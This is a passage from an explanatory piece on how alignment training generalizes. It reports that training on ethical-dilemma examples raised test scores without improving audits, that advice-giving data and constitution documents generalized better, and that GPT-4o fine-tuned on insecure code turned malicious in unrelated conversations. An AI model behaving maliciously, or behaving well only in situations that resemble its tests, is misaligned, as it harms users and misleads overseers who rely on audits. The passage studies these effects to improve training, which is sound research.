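The obvious method was to train the model on good responses to similar dilemmas. This raised its test scores but did not improve its results on separate audits. The model had apparently learned a good habit that was limited to that kind of dilemma.

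Training on examples that looked less like the test generalized better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. The model was giving advice in those examples rather than acting, so it couldn't simply copy the right action from a similar scene. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

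These results suggest that a careful dataset should contain varied situations and good explanations, as well as correct verdicts. A bare comparison records which response is better but not why. The explanations would also need checking, since people can write fluent reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's experiment showed.

This approach doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Researchers can't yet predict when the effects of training will stay narrow and when they will spread. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious in conversations about other subjects, and training it on a small amount of correct health advice largely reversed this. But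 training Claude on good answers to ethical dilemmas did little to improve its behavior outside the test they resembled.
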